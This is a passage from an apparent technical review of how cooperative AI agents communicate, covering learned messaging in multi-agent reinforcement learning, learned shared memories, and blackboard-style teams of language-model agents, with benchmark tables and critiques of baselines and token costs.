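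The rule also has a practical problem, because an agent needs its teammate's belief to compare it with its own. The agents would have to exchange these eight numbers at every step before deciding whether to exchange a longer message, and a fair count of the communication should include them.

### Late messages and new partners

Most of these agents learn on a channel that delivers every message immediately. Foerster and colleagues, however, added random noise to DIAL's messages during training and found it essential. The noise pushed the messages towards two well-separated values, which the agents could round to 0 or 1 without losing the meaning. Training with noise prepares agents for small distortions but not for messages that arrive late or never. In Kim and colleagues' tests, a version of DIAL that kept reusing the last message from each silent agent took longer to catch the prey than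 SchedNet did, which they attribute to the outdated messages. In the survey *Communication Methods in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Wittner (2026) still lists robustness under realistic communication conditions as a gap and finds no method that is best for every problem.

Lost messages are especially harmful to agents that have learned to rely on silence, as they were to the truck's dispatcher. If messages were occasionally lost during training, a car would learn to be less certain that silence means a clear junction, but it would then need other evidence that the junction is clear.

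Agents that learn together also develop a code that only they understand. Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, note that such conventions are typically efficient but arbitrary, and fail with unfamiliar partners. One remedy is to give the agents a vocabulary. *Towards Language-Augmented Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains agents to describe their observations in a simple language defined by people. These agents did better on every task than agents that invented their own codes, and agents without communication did worst. Their messages were also shorter, averaging 1.19 words or symbols, compared with two or four decimal numbers for the invented codes. According to *A MARL Centered Reference Architecture for Large Language Model Augmentation* (2026), the method also improved cooperation with new partners. A new partner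 that knows the vocabulary can understand the messages it receives, but it still has to learn when the other agents would have sent one.

### Do the tasks need communication?

A task that agents can do well without messages is a poor test of when to send them. *Generalising Multi-Agent Cooperation through Task-Agnostic Communication* (2024) rejects SMAC, a popular set of StarCraft battles, for this reason. In many of the battles, agents can win by following a fixed sequence of actions, knowing only the time and their own identity. A small change to the traffic junction task can also remove most of the need for messages. Ding and colleagues found that communication hardly mattered if cars could see one cell ahead, because they then had enough time to brake.

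Tessera and colleagues trained agents with and without memory on 37 scenarios from widely used benchmarks. Memory improved the results in only 16 of them (43%). In the rest, agents without memory did as well by reacting to what they could see at the moment. *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (2025) had earlier raised similar doubts about three of the benchmarks, including SMAX, a faster version of the StarCraft battles. However, Tessera and colleagues found that memory helped in all 12 SMAX scenarios.

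A task that does not need memory may still need communication. In 26 of the 37 scenarios, or 70%, one agent's private information helped to predict what another would do. The agents' behaviour was therefore linked, but a message would not necessarily have improved it. The results also depend on the two training methods in the study. For example, memory brought no significant benefit in the card game Hanabi, but Tessera and colleagues attribute this to the agents failing to use it well.

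Researchers have responded by making communication necessary. Singh and colleagues removed the cars' view of one another. *M2I2* (2025) uses tasks designed for communication, such as Hallway, in which agents that see only their own positions must reach a goal at the same time. These tasks can show that agents have learned to exchange information, but they are less suitable for studying when agents should stay silent if the agents need messages nearly all the time.

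The agents without communication also need a fair chance to learn. Three papers that tested IC3Net on similar tasks report very different results for them:

| Task and measure | Paper | IC3Net | No communication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium traffic junction, episodes without a collision | Singh and colleagues | 89.3% | 3.4% |
| Medium traffic junction, episodes without a collision | Ding and colleagues | 78.1% | 79.2% |
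| Predators on a 10 × 10 grid, average steps | Singh and colleagues | 13.0 | 28.0 |
| Predators on a 10 × 10 grid, average steps | Kaman | 27.2 | 40.0 |
| Predators on a 20 × 20 grid, average steps | Singh and colleagues | 52.4 | 75.0 |
| Predators on a 20 × 20 grid, average steps | Kaman | 75.3 | 80.0 |

Ding and colleagues say their traffic was heavier than in the original settings. That should have made driving without messages more dangerous, yet agents that didn't communicate did far better than in Singh and colleagues' tests. The differences in training probably matter as much as communication does. They may also have put IC3Net at a disadvantage, since Ding and colleagues ran it with its default settings.

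In Kaman's tests, IC3Net did only about as well as the agents without communication in the original IC3Net paper. Kaman's own agents without communication almost always reached the time limit of 40 or 80 steps. The new gate therefore beat an IC3Net that had learned much less than the original, and the gate's advantage on the larger grid might disappear against a well-trained IC3Net.

In one of the games Sukhbaatar and colleagues used to test CommNet, the baseline was weak because the agents trained without communication did worse than chance. Five agents chosen from a pool of 500 each pull one of five levers, and they score the share of levers that at least one agent pulls. CommNet scored 0.94 and the agents without communication 0.59. If every agent picked a lever at random, the chance that at least one agent pulled a given lever would be 1 − (4/5)⁵, for an average score of 0.67. CommNet's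 messages still helped, but the gain over random choice was 0.27, compared with 0.35 over the published baseline.

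## Neural networks that learn to write to a shared memory, 2019 to 2026

Most of the learned messages described so far lasted for one step, so an agent could not look them up later. Some researchers have given agents a lasting store that neural networks can learn to use. The store is a block of numbers, often a few hundred, and each agent's network reads it and overwrites parts of it. The agents learn their own rules for reading and writing, so no programmer decides what the numbers mean.

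### Taking turns at the memory

Pesce and Montana (2019), in *Improving Coordination in Small-Scale Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning through Memory-Driven Communication*, present a system called MD-MADDPG. It adds a shared memory of 200 numbers to MADDPG, an existing method that uses critics during training. The agents use the memory in a fixed order. On its turn, each agent goes through four steps:

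1. It encodes its observation as a list of numbers, e.
2. It reads the memory, m, through a gate. The agent's network calculates a value between 0 and 1 for each number in the memory and multiplies the two, so 0 hides the number and 1 leaves it unchanged.
3. It writes. The network calculates new content c, an input gate g and a forget gate f, and replaces each number in the memory with m′ = g × c + f × m.
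4. It chooses an action based on e, what it read and the new memory m′.

The next agent then reads m′. When all the agents have chosen, they act at the same time.

Suppose one number in the memory is 0.8 and an agent's new content for it is −0.5. If g is 0.9 and f is 0.1, the result is −0.37, so the agent has largely replaced the old value. If g is 0.1 and f is 0.9, the result is 0.67, so the value has changed little. An agent therefore always takes its turn but can come close to staying silent, whereas IC3Net's gate was either on or off.

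Older content fades as other agents write. If every forget gate is 0.8, about a third of an entry remains after five more writes (0.8⁵). When each agent writes once per step, five writes take two and a half steps in a team of two and less than one step in a team of six.

*ARM* (2026), which studies a memory inside a single network, gives a reason for blending entries when space is short. Suppose one slot has to stand for two values, 2 and 6, and a reader will need the 2 with probability 3/4. Storing only the 2 gives an average squared error of 4. Storing the weighted average, which is 3, lowers the error to 3, but the reader then gets a value that was never written to the memory.

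### What the shared memory improved

Pesce and Montana mostly tested teams of two, to make the agents' communication easier to study. In five of the six tasks, the agents had to reach landmarks. Some of these tasks also required them to arrive at the same time, arrive one after the other, or swap landmarks after arriving. In the sixth task, Waterworld, they had to catch moving food together and avoid poison. The table gives the average reward over 1,000 test episodes. MADDPG's agents share no information when they act, while those in the second column see all of one another's observations. MAAC's critics select which information to use during training.

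| Task | MADDPG | All observations shared | CommNet | MAAC | MD-MADDPG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach landmarks | −2.30 | −2.29 | −2.70 | −4.72 | −2.27 |
| The same with limited vision | −2.62 | −2.67 | −2.78 | −3.17 | −2.68 |
| Arrive together | 75.8 | 192.9 | 188.0 | 161.4 | 92.9 |
| Arrive in sequence | 126.0 | 117.5 | 131.7 | 90.1 | 130.2 |
| Arrive, then swap | 125.6 | 87.0 | 109.6 | 75.7 | 129.6 |
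| Waterworld | 262.3 | 99.3 | 139.3 | – | 504.0 |

The shared memory had a large advantage only in Waterworld, where agents with the memory caught about 26 pieces of food per episode, compared with 14 for MADDPG. In the task of arriving together, agents that shared all their observations earned twice as much reward as agents that used the memory.

Even the Waterworld result does not prove that sharing helped. MADDPG's agents choose each action from the current observation alone. MD-MADDPG's memory let each agent receive information from a teammate and also store its own past observations. Pesce and Montana did not test a version with a separate private memory for each agent, which could have distinguished the two benefits.

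Adding random noise to the memory after training cut the Waterworld reward from 504 to 24, so the agents relied on the memory's contents there. In most of the other tasks the reward hardly changed, and in the task of arriving together it doubled to 187. Agents that lost the ability to read or write did badly at every task, including the simplest one, which MADDPG's agents performed well without a memory, so that test mainly shows that the network stops working when it loses a part.

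The training method may also limit what agents learn to write. In DIAL, the sender learns from the receiver's error, but MD-MADDPG's published algorithm adjusts an agent's writing rule only through that agent's own action, which depends partly on the updated memory, m′. If an entry helps only the next reader, the writer's network gets no direct signal to write more like it.

Larger teams gave mixed results. On the simplest task, MD-MADDPG had the highest reward with three to six agents, but its lead was almost gone at six. With limited vision, it did best with five agents, but with six its reward was −39.8, compared with −18.7 for MADDPG. Pesce and Montana planned to study how the order of writing affects larger teams. They proposed letting only the relevant agents change the memory at any moment, perhaps with one agent as a "scheduler" that controls access and decides what the others can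 share. A scheduler was also a central part of Hearsay-II, but this one could learn its rule.

### Competing for a few slots

In *Coordination Among Neural Modules Through a Shared Global Workspace* (2021), Goyal, Didolkar and colleagues made the parts of a network compete for access to a shared memory. Their design follows global workspace theory from cognitive science, in which specialised processes in the mind share information through a common channel of limited capacity. They note that writers on the theory sometimes call this shared store a blackboard.

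The workspace has a small number of slots, each holding a list of numbers. Modules write to it and read from it through attention, which compares a query, representing the information sought, with a key for each available item. Attention then averages the items' contents, giving more weight to those whose keys match the query better.

In the write step, each slot forms a query from its current contents and compares it with every module's key. Suppose three modules score 2, 1 and 0. In soft competition, a softmax turns these scores into weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the slot receives a blend in those proportions. In hard competition with two winners, only the top two modules contribute, with weights of 0.73 and 0.27. Input and forget gates then combine the result with the slot's old contents. Finally, all the modules read from the slots at once, each using its own query to get a weighted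 mixture of their contents.

Communicating through a shared memory takes fewer comparisons than having every module attend to every other. With 100 modules, direct attention takes 100 × 100 = 10,000 comparisons. With eight memory slots, writing and reading take 800 each.

Goyal and colleagues expected a small workspace to make the modules share only what mattered. They varied the number of slots in a network that predicts the paths of bouncing balls. The separation score below measures how well the network keeps the balls apart in its internal description, where 1 is perfect.

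| Slots | Separation score | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| No workspace, modules communicate in pairs | 0.28 | 0.083 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.135 |
| 4 | 0.49 | 0.059 |
| 5 | 0.92 | 0.035 |
| 8 | 0.89 | 0.039 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.080 |

A workspace of the right size more than halved the error, but one with two slots did worse than no workspace at all. The fall between eight and ten slots supports the idea of a limit, though it is surprisingly steep for such a small change. A designer would have to find the right number of slots by testing.

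The gain was smaller in a test that required a network to track a hidden object through a video. A standard transformer, the type of network used in language models, located the object in 70.8% of cases. Soft competition raised this to 71.3% and hard competition, with five writers, to 71.1%. Excluding the weaker writers therefore had no clear benefit over giving them less weight. In another test, networks that answered questions about pictures learned much more slowly if the workspace was reset at every layer.

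These modules are parts of one network and train together on the same error. None has a separate body, a private reward or a slow link to the others. The results show that a small shared store can help a network organise its computation, but they provide little evidence about agents that use up limited resources with each message.

*Stateful active facilitator* (Liu, Shah and colleagues, 2022) used the same kind of competition with separate agents, whose messages compete to enter the slots. What the agents read back goes only to the critic, and after training they act without the store, so it can improve what they learn but cannot pass information between them. The method did better than two standard ones in games where several agents cooperate to collect treasure. Every method's performance fell by more than half when a treasure required two agents instead of one, and all of them failed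 when it required three.

An earlier version, in *Coordinating Policies Among Multiple Agents via an Intelligent Communication Channel* (2022), let agents use the shared message when choosing how to act, but penalized them for relying on it. The penalty was the KL divergence between an agent's action probabilities with the message and without it. Agents could write without penalty, and reading was penalized only when it changed what they were likely to do.

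### A memory that every agent updates at every step

In the Shared Recurrent Memory Transformer (*SRMT*; Sagirova, Kuratov and Burtsev, 2025), each agent writes only to its own memory, a list of numbers, but can read the memories of all the agents. At each step, an agent combines its memory with its recent and current observations, uses attention to read the pooled memories, chooses an action and calculates a new memory. The new memories replace the old ones after all the agents have chosen, so each agent reads what the others wrote one step earlier. Because each memory has a single writer and all the memories change together, the agents don't need the locks that slowed the parallel version of Hearsay-II.

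In the main test, two agents start in rooms at opposite ends of a corridor too narrow for them to pass each other. Each has to reach the other's room, so one must let the other through first. They see only a 5 × 5 area. The researchers also trained the same network with private memories, a comparison missing from MD-MADDPG's tests. The table gives the share of episodes in which both agents reached their goals.

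| Reward during training | Shared memory | Private memory | No memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| For arriving and for moving towards the goal | 1.0 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| For arriving, with a penalty for each move | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| For arriving only | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

Agents with shared memory did better than those with private memory under the first two rewards. But under the first, agents with no memory also succeeded every time, so the task did not require sharing. With the penalty for moving, RATE, another type of private memory, reached 0.6. The averages are rough, since each comes from five to ten training runs and most runs either succeeded or failed almost completely. The advantage of shared memory was clearer in longer corridors. The agents had trained in corridors of 3 to 30 cells. With the penalty for moving, those with private memories always failed once the corridor reached 400 cells,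 while those with shared memory still had the best results at 1,000.

A second experiment isolates communication better. One agent stays still and knows whether the goal is to the left or right of a junction. The other has to walk to the junction and turn the correct way, but can learn the direction only from the shared memory. The walking agent succeeded in 90% of episodes with sharing and 40% without.

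Sagirova and colleagues also tested teams of 64 or more agents that received a new destination each time they reached one. In most settings, these teams did better than other teams that learned to cooperate or had private memories, but in a simulated warehouse they only matched the best of those, MAMBA, at 1.51 destinations reached per step. Adding a specialised route planner improved the warehouse result, but Follower, another method built around route planning, still did better. In two StarCraft battles, the gain over a standard method was two percentage points, within the variation between runs.

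Sagirova and colleagues describe the communication as unconstrained. Agents incur no penalty for writing or reading, so broadcasting at every step is reasonable, as Pynadath and Tambe's theorem would suggest. But 1,024 agents each reading 1,024 memories makes more than a million comparisons per step. In the researchers' tests, a team of that size needed 7,520 megabytes of computer memory, compared with 1,376 without sharing, and ran at about half the speed.

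### Shared memory between language models

Language models already store numbers that other agents could read. As a model processes text, it saves keys and values for each word or word fragment in a KV cache to avoid recalculating them. In *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), agents pass on this cache instead of text. The paper proves that, if the agents use the same model, an agent produces the same output from the cache as it would by processing the earlier agents' outputs itself.

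In *Task-Oriented Key-Layer KV Communication for Efficient Latent Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026), four agents work in a fixed order. Each adds to the memory it inherits, and only the last produces words. In *SkillMem* (2026), agents share one stored memory, and each agent's role affects which parts it reads.

Agents can save time by sharing caches instead of text, but the caches are large. *When Latent Agents Lie* (2026) reports that agents sharing full caches gave better answers than similar agents exchanging text, and took an estimated 2.4 seconds instead of 3.0. But they had to transfer an average of 279 megabytes of cache.

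Some newer systems also learn when to use the memory. *Dual Latent Memory for Visual Multi-agent System* (2026) trains writing before reading. In the first stage, the system uses its memory at random moments, so it practices writing often. In the second, the writing rule stays fixed while agents learn to consult the memory when they need it. The third stage trains the writing and reading rules together. This order avoids the problem Foerster and colleagues described, in which senders stop communicating before receivers learn to use their messages.

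*Octopus* (Sha, Li and Zhao, 2026) lets a model split its work among branches, each starting with a copy of its parent's state. A branch can consult another's memory directly, and the model learns when this is worthwhile from the final result alone. After this training, a small model answered 48.3% of the questions in BrowseComp-Plus, a test of research skills, matching OpenAI's much larger o3. The branches, like the modules in the shared workspace, belong to one model.

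In *Learning What to Retain* (2026), a write gate controls whether a new record enters the shared memory. It scores the record on its relevance to the task and its difference from what the memory already holds, and training adjusts the balance between the two. A higher score makes admission more likely. The first record needs only to be relevant because the memory is still empty.

### Who decides when to write

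| Design | When writing happens | What happens to older contents |
|---|---|---|
| MD-MADDPG | On each agent's turn, at every step | They fade as other agents write |
| Shared global workspace | At every stage, by the modules that win space | Each slot's gates keep part of them |
| Shared Recurrent Memory Transformer | At every step, by every agent | Each agent replaces its own entry |
| *Learning What to Retain* | When the gate admits a record | Earlier records stay separate |

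Only the last design includes a decision about whether to write. Modules compete to write, but their weights always add up to 1, so some module supplies new content even when none has anything useful. The slot's input gate can then reduce how much of that content enters. In the first three designs, training also doesn't penalize writing, so an agent or module has no incentive to write less.

### Contents that nobody can read

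Engineers could follow Hearsay-II's work by reading its hypotheses, but they cannot read a list of 200 learned numbers this way, so they cannot easily find or correct a false entry. Blending agents' entries also removes any record of who wrote what. The Shared Recurrent Memory Transformer keeps each agent's entry separate, but what the entries mean is still unknown. A new agent would have to train with the team before it could use either memory.

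Pesce and Montana tried to interpret their shared memory by reducing its 200 numbers to the three combinations that varied most. These tended to be high while agents were working and low once they had finished, which Pesce and Montana took to mean that agents used the memory more heavily while working. That interpretation is uncertain because the method assigns the high and low ends of each scale arbitrarily. Sagirova and colleagues found that two agents' memories became more alike as the agents approached each other and less alike after they left the corridor. This shows that the memories reflect the agents' situation, but it doesn't show what one agent learned from the other.

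*Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (2026) uses a more direct test. It copies workspace contents from one run of a network into another and checks whether the answer changes to the one the copied information implies. In two networks with a slot workspace like the one Goyal and colleagues designed, the standard transplant produced the expected answer in 235 and 213 of 512 cases. Copying the first three writes together raised this to 432 and 416, about as often as the networks answered correctly when they processed the same combination of facts themselves. The information was spread over several writes, so inspecting only one would have missed part of it.

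## Language-model agents on a blackboard, 2023 to 2026

Language-model agents post ordinary text, so engineers can again read the blackboard they share. Designers also no longer have to write each contributor's knowledge by hand, which was a large obstacle in the 1980s. They can now create a contributor by describing its role in a few sentences. The contributors don't need a special notation either, since a language model can usually work with plain English, a table or a piece of code.

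Reading, however, has become much more expensive. Providers usually charge for each token (a word or part of a word) that a language model reads or writes. A team of models that read its board as often as Hearsay-II did could spend most of its budget on reading. The entries also fill each model's context, the limited amount of text it can work with at once.

### MetaGPT's message pool

*MetaGPT* (Hong, Zhuge and colleagues, 2023), one of the first designs, already limited what each agent read. It simulates a software company with five roles. The product manager writes the requirements, the architect turns them into a design, the project manager divides up the work, engineers write the code, and a quality engineer tests it. All five roles publish their documents to a shared message pool, so no agent has to ask another for a document and wait for the reply.

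In MetaGPT, each agent subscribes only to the messages its role needs, because Hong and colleagues warn that agents would be overloaded if everyone received everything. The architect, for example, follows the requirements but has little use for the quality engineer's documents. An agent starts work only when it has everything it depends on. This resembles a trigger in Hearsay-II, but MetaGPT fixes the order of work in advance, so the message pool has little influence on which agent acts next.

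MetaGPT solved 85.9% of the problems in HumanEval, a test of short Python programs. That result is for the whole system, which also runs and repairs code, so it does not show how much the subscriptions helped.

### One cycle of LbMAS

Han and Zhang (2025), in *Exploring Advanced LLM Multi-Agent Systems Based on Blackboard Architecture*, returned to the classical arrangement, in which the contents of the blackboard affect who acts next. Their system, LbMAS, answers questions in mathematics, science and general knowledge. For each question, a language model first invents several suitable experts. They join five permanent agents:

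- The planner breaks a hard question into smaller tasks.
- The critic points out errors in posts and makes their authors reconsider.
- The conflict-resolver looks for posts that contradict each other.
- The cleaner deletes useless or repetitive posts.
- The decider judges whether the board holds enough for an answer and, if so, gives it.

A round then proceeds as follows:

1. The control unit, itself a language model, reads the question, the board and a description of each agent, and chooses which agents will act.
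2. The first of these reads the whole public board and adds a post. The next reads the board with that post on it, and so on.
3. If the conflict-resolver finds a contradiction, it names the authors, who discuss it in a private space. Each then writes a new post on the public board. The other agents do not have to read the discussion.

The rounds continue until the decider gives an answer or the team has completed four rounds. In a second version, all the agents answer at the end, and the system takes the answer most similar to the others. The two versions scored almost the same. The agents have no memory of their own, so they depend on the board even for what they wrote earlier.

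So a central model still chooses which agents act, as Hearsay-II's scheduler did. Han and Zhang also tried removing the control unit and letting each agent decide whether to respond to the board.

| Test | Tokens with control unit | Tokens without | Accuracy with control unit | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 5.1 million | 18.8 million | 85.2% | 85.5% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 3.0 million | 13.3 million | 54.0% | 53.5% |
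| MATH (competition mathematics) | 4.7 million | 13.9 million | 72.6% | 72.8% |

Without the control unit, the team used about three to four and a half times as many tokens for nearly the same accuracy. Some of the extra tokens must have gone into deciding whether to contribute, because an agent has to read the board before it can choose to stay silent.

### Was the team better than one model?

LbMAS averaged 81.68% over six tests. ChatEval, the best of the fixed multi-agent systems in the comparison, averaged 80.56%, and a single Qwen model that reasoned step by step averaged 80.09%. Nearly all of the lead over the single model comes from GPQA, where LbMAS scored 54.0% and the single model 44.9%. The single model did better on MATH, scoring 76.4% against 72.8% for LbMAS.

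One reason for the MATH result is that LbMAS randomly assigned each agent either Qwen 2.5 or Llama 3.1, and Llama was much weaker at mathematics. A team using only Qwen scored 78.6%, 2.2 points more than Qwen alone, while a team using only Llama scored 58.4%, 3.8 points less than Llama alone. Perhaps the weaker agents gave one another more errors to build on. Both models date from 2024, and newer models have since surpassed these scores.

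All the agents agreed on an answer for 89.8% of the MMLU questions, 52.5% of the GPQA questions and 29.4% of the MATH questions. The team still answered almost three quarters of the MATH questions correctly, so full agreement would be a poor signal for ending the discussion. Raising the limit on discussion from two rounds to eight changed the scores by at most two points, up on MATH and down on the other two tests.

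For the 500 MATH questions, LbMAS used 4.7 million tokens, or about 9,400 per question. ChatEval used 5.5 million, and three systems that first search for a good workflow used between 5.4 and 16.7 million. MultiPersona used the fewest tokens, 2.2 million, but scored only 65.8%. The token comparison leaves out the single Qwen model, which scored higher than any of these systems.

### How rereading adds up

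Suppose k agents work for r rounds, and each posts m tokens per round. Before each round, every agent reads the whole board. At the start of round t the board holds km(t − 1) tokens, and k agents read it, so the total number of tokens read is

k × km × (0 + 1 + … + (r − 1)) = k²m × r(r − 1)/2.

With five agents, ten rounds and posts of 200 tokens, the team writes 10,000 tokens and reads 225,000. Doubling the number of agents would raise the tokens read to 900,000, and doubling the number of rounds instead would raise them to 950,000.

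The next table shows several remedies applied to the team of five, assuming that a subscriber follows two of the five authors, a cleaner deletes half of each round's posts, and a summary is at most 1,000 tokens long.

| What each agent reads before a round | Tokens read in total |
|---|---|
| The whole board | 225,000 |
| What remains after cleaning | 139,500, including 27,000 by the cleaner |
| Posts from the authors it subscribes to | 90,000 |
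| A summary | 61,000, including 16,000 by the summariser |
| Only posts that are new since its last read | 45,000 |

Subscriptions need no extra agent, but somebody has to predict what each role will find useful. In the sample blackboard from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, agents subscribe to changes in particular named entries. A subscriber will miss a useful post under a name it doesn't follow, so the team loses some of the unforeseen combinations that made blackboards attractive. A summary may omit a detail that turns out to matter, and any mistake in it reaches everyone.

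Reading only new posts avoids both problems if the agent keeps the old ones in its context, but the model then has to take them into account each time it runs. Providers can reduce the computation by storing earlier calculations, though the old posts still take up space in the context.

A cleaner can improve accuracy as well as save tokens. When Han and Zhang had the cleaner mark redundant posts instead of deleting them, accuracy fell on all three tests, by 0.5 to 1.6 points. The drops are small but consistent, as we would expect if useless posts distract the agents that read them.

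### Smaller views and stricter entries

*PatchBoard* (Zhang, Shi et al., 2026) provides better evidence that agents can read too much. Each worker in this system sees only an extract of the board, with the fields its role needs, recent changes and short summaries of older material, but it can request more. On ALFWorld, a set of household tasks that agents carry out through text commands, extracts larger than the smallest one tested used more tokens without improving the success rate. Removing the limits altogether caused one of the two largest drops in success among the changes tested.

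PatchBoard also restricts what agents can write to the board. At the start, one agent designs the board's structure and specifies which parts each worker may change. An ordinary program then checks that each proposed entry has the right format, that the worker has permission to make it, and that it fits the structure. A worker can also make its entry conditional on an earlier entry still having the value the worker read. In the parallel version of Hearsay-II, a knowledge source could protect itself similarly by tagging the entries it relied on.

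PatchBoard succeeded in 84.6% of 630 runs, compared with 61.6% for Flock, an existing blackboard framework. It also did better than a plain blackboard and a blackboard with a fixed structure but without PatchBoard's full set of checks. Language models can work without a fixed format, but a team of them may still benefit from one.

The checks cannot establish whether an entry is true. When Zhang and colleagues inserted false claims, 43% got through, compared with 70% on the plain blackboard. Hunt and colleagues favour a compromise for their commercial board, with entries in ordinary prose and a small set of exact fields that determine who receives them.

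### Requests that any agent can answer

*LLM-Based Multi-Agent Blackboard System for Information Discovery in Data Science* (Salemi, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which an agent can ask for information it knows it is missing. The system answers questions using a large collection of files. A main agent has to find the right files and write a program that calculates the answer.

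The system groups the files, by default according to their names, and gives each group to a file agent, which studies a sample of them in advance. When the main agent needs data, it posts a request on the blackboard without naming a recipient. Every file agent and a web-search agent read the request and decide whether they can help. Agents that can help reply with the relevant files and instructions for using them. In one example, three of eight helper agents replied and together identified all the files needed.

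The main agent broadcasts its requests, but the replies go to a separate board that only it reads. Salemi and colleagues kept the replies private to stop the helpers from influencing one another.

The researchers compared this arrangement with one in which the main agent assigns tasks to helpers by name, and with a standard retrieval program that selects five files. The table gives average scores over three sets of questions.

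| Model | Retrieval program | Assigned helpers | Volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | 3.9% | 5.0% | 7.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14.5% | 14.5% | 16.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 18.5% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Claude 4 Opus | 23.0% | 27.6% | 31.4% |

A fourth method, which put all the files into the model's context, scored between 1% and 8%. Volunteers scored highest with every model, by 2.0 to 4.5 percentage points. The weakest model had the largest relative gain in average score, at 57%.

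With Gemini 2.5 Pro, volunteers helped most when there were many files to search. In astronomy, which had 1,556 files, the score rose from 8.5% with assigned helpers to 18.0% with volunteers. A main agent can hardly know what each helper holds in a collection of that size, so it is likely to ask the wrong one. However, volunteers were worse than assigned helpers at finding the right files for questions about law and wildfires.

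On a sample of 50 questions, the volunteers cost 1.8 times as much as the assigned helpers but took about the same time. When helpers volunteer, each one has to consider every request, including those it cannot answer. The assigned helpers did not have the same budget, so some of the improvement may come from the extra work.

### Choosing the next action by search

Control of a blackboard can be very simple. In *AgentsCAD* (2026), which checks designs for 3D printing, the agents read from and write to the board in a fixed order. If an early agent finds no problem, the later ones do not run.

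*ARIADNE* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2026) writes programs for programming contests and, like BB1, devotes much more computing to control. The four parts of its blackboard hold a fixed description of the problem, rival strategies, tests that earlier drafts failed, and possible repairs. A test that exposed a mistake in one draft can then be used to check all the others.

ARIADNE chooses which draft to develop by Monte Carlo tree search, a method that balances promising options against those it has hardly tried. After each test, a draft gets a reward that depends mainly on correctness. The search then gives each option the score

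average reward + C√(ln(N + 1)/n),

where n is the number of times it has tried this option, N is the number of visits to the point where the options divide, and C sets the weight of exploration. Suppose C is 1 and N is 10. Draft A has an average reward of 0.6 after eight tries, and draft B has 0.4 after two. Their scores are 1.15 and 1.50. ARIADNE picks at random but favours higher scores, so with its default settings it would choose B about 64% of the time. If B continued to do badly, its score would fall and the search would return to A.

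With GPT-4o, ARIADNE solved 46.7% of CodeContests problems on the first attempt, compared with 26.1% for CodeSim, the best of three earlier systems. Wei and colleagues also ran the same agents and blackboard but replaced the search method with a simpler rule that always takes the action that looks best at the moment. This version solved 36.4%, so the search method accounts for about half of the lead. The other half could come from the blackboard or from the agents that test and repair the code. The experiments cannot separate these two effects because they do not include a version without the blackboard.

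ARIADNE also used more tokens on these problems, 5.0 million compared with CodeSim's 2.6 million. The number of tokens per solved problem was similar, at about 65,000 for ARIADNE and 62,000 for CodeSim. CodeSim might have solved more problems if it had been given as many tokens as ARIADNE.

### Team structures on an equal budget

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) controlled for this by giving each team the same total number of steps as a single agent, so each member had fewer. They compared four kinds of team with single agents on six sets of tasks, in 260 combinations of model, task and structure.

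In an independent team, the agents work alone, and a final step joins their answers without checking them. A centralised team has a coordinator that assigns work and checks the results. In a decentralised team, every agent exchanges messages with every other in rounds of debate. A hybrid team has a coordinator, and its agents also exchange some messages directly. The table shows the relative difference between each team's success rate and the single agent's.

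| Task | One agent's success | Independent | Centralised | Decentralised | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +81% | +75% | +73% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | −1% | +6% | −1% |
| Repairing software | 52.2% | −15% | −3% | −5% | −2% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −70% | −50% | −42% | −39% |

Financial questions are easy to divide among agents because one can read the news while another reads company filings, and both findings are useful. The Minecraft tasks, however, require a sequence of dependent steps. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials into place and crafted the wall. A team assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to a second and the crafting to a third. The third agent could have seen all of this information itself, so the messages used up steps without adding anything new.

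The next table gives averages over all the tasks. Overhead is the number of extra turns the team took, compared with a single agent.

| Structure | Success | Overhead | Error factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 46.6% | 0% | 1.0 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 58% | 17.2 |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | 263% | 7.8 |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 285% | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 515% | 5.1 |

The error factor of 17 for independent teams estimates, from the agents' logs, how much extra work coordination failures caused. It does not measure how many more wrong answers the teams gave. They failed on 63% of the tasks and single agents on 53%, a ratio of about 1.2.

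Kim and colleagues also report that success levels off at about 0.39 messages per turn. The evidence for this figure is thin, which limits its use as a guide to how often agents should communicate. The researchers used one message rate for each structure, so the curve is based on only three rates. Their formula predicts 33% success for hybrid teams, but those teams achieved 45%.

Their best-known rule is that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. It held for 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark in two sets of computing tasks. But the statistical term behind the rule was no longer significant when the researchers allowed for having only six benchmarks. Decentralised teams also outperformed single agents on office tasks where single agents already succeeded 63% of the time.

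Kim and colleagues did not include blackboards in their study. They explain that classical blackboards assume structured messages, which limits their direct use with language models, although LbMAS had already worked with free text. In the study's decentralised teams, agents sent everything to everyone. This resembles a blackboard that all agents read in full, except that the teams had no shared record to return to.

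Kim and colleagues found that when a team on a fixed budget grew beyond three or four agents, each agent had too little capacity left for reasoning. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that teams building web applications used the fewest tokens per agent with about eight agents. The team's total still rose with each added agent, so a team of eight does not necessarily use the fewest tokens for a given job.

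### Sharing early without a controller

The results in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Shared Context* (Mao, Gu and colleagues, 2026) do not fit the 45% rule. The paper's system, DeLM, has no coordinator. Its agents write software in their own workspaces and share a log of findings and a queue of tasks. Only the first agent to claim a task gets it, as with Linda's **in** operation, but the task stays visible with that agent's name on it.

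Agents post failed approaches, summaries of finished tasks, and facts with their evidence. They attach files separately, so others open only those they need. Their written instructions are to post when a result could allow another agent to proceed, even if they have not run new checks, and to leave out routine progress reports. They read the log when they start and before they take up a new part of the problem or a new explanation for a fault, combine their work, or submit it. Each read returns only new posts.

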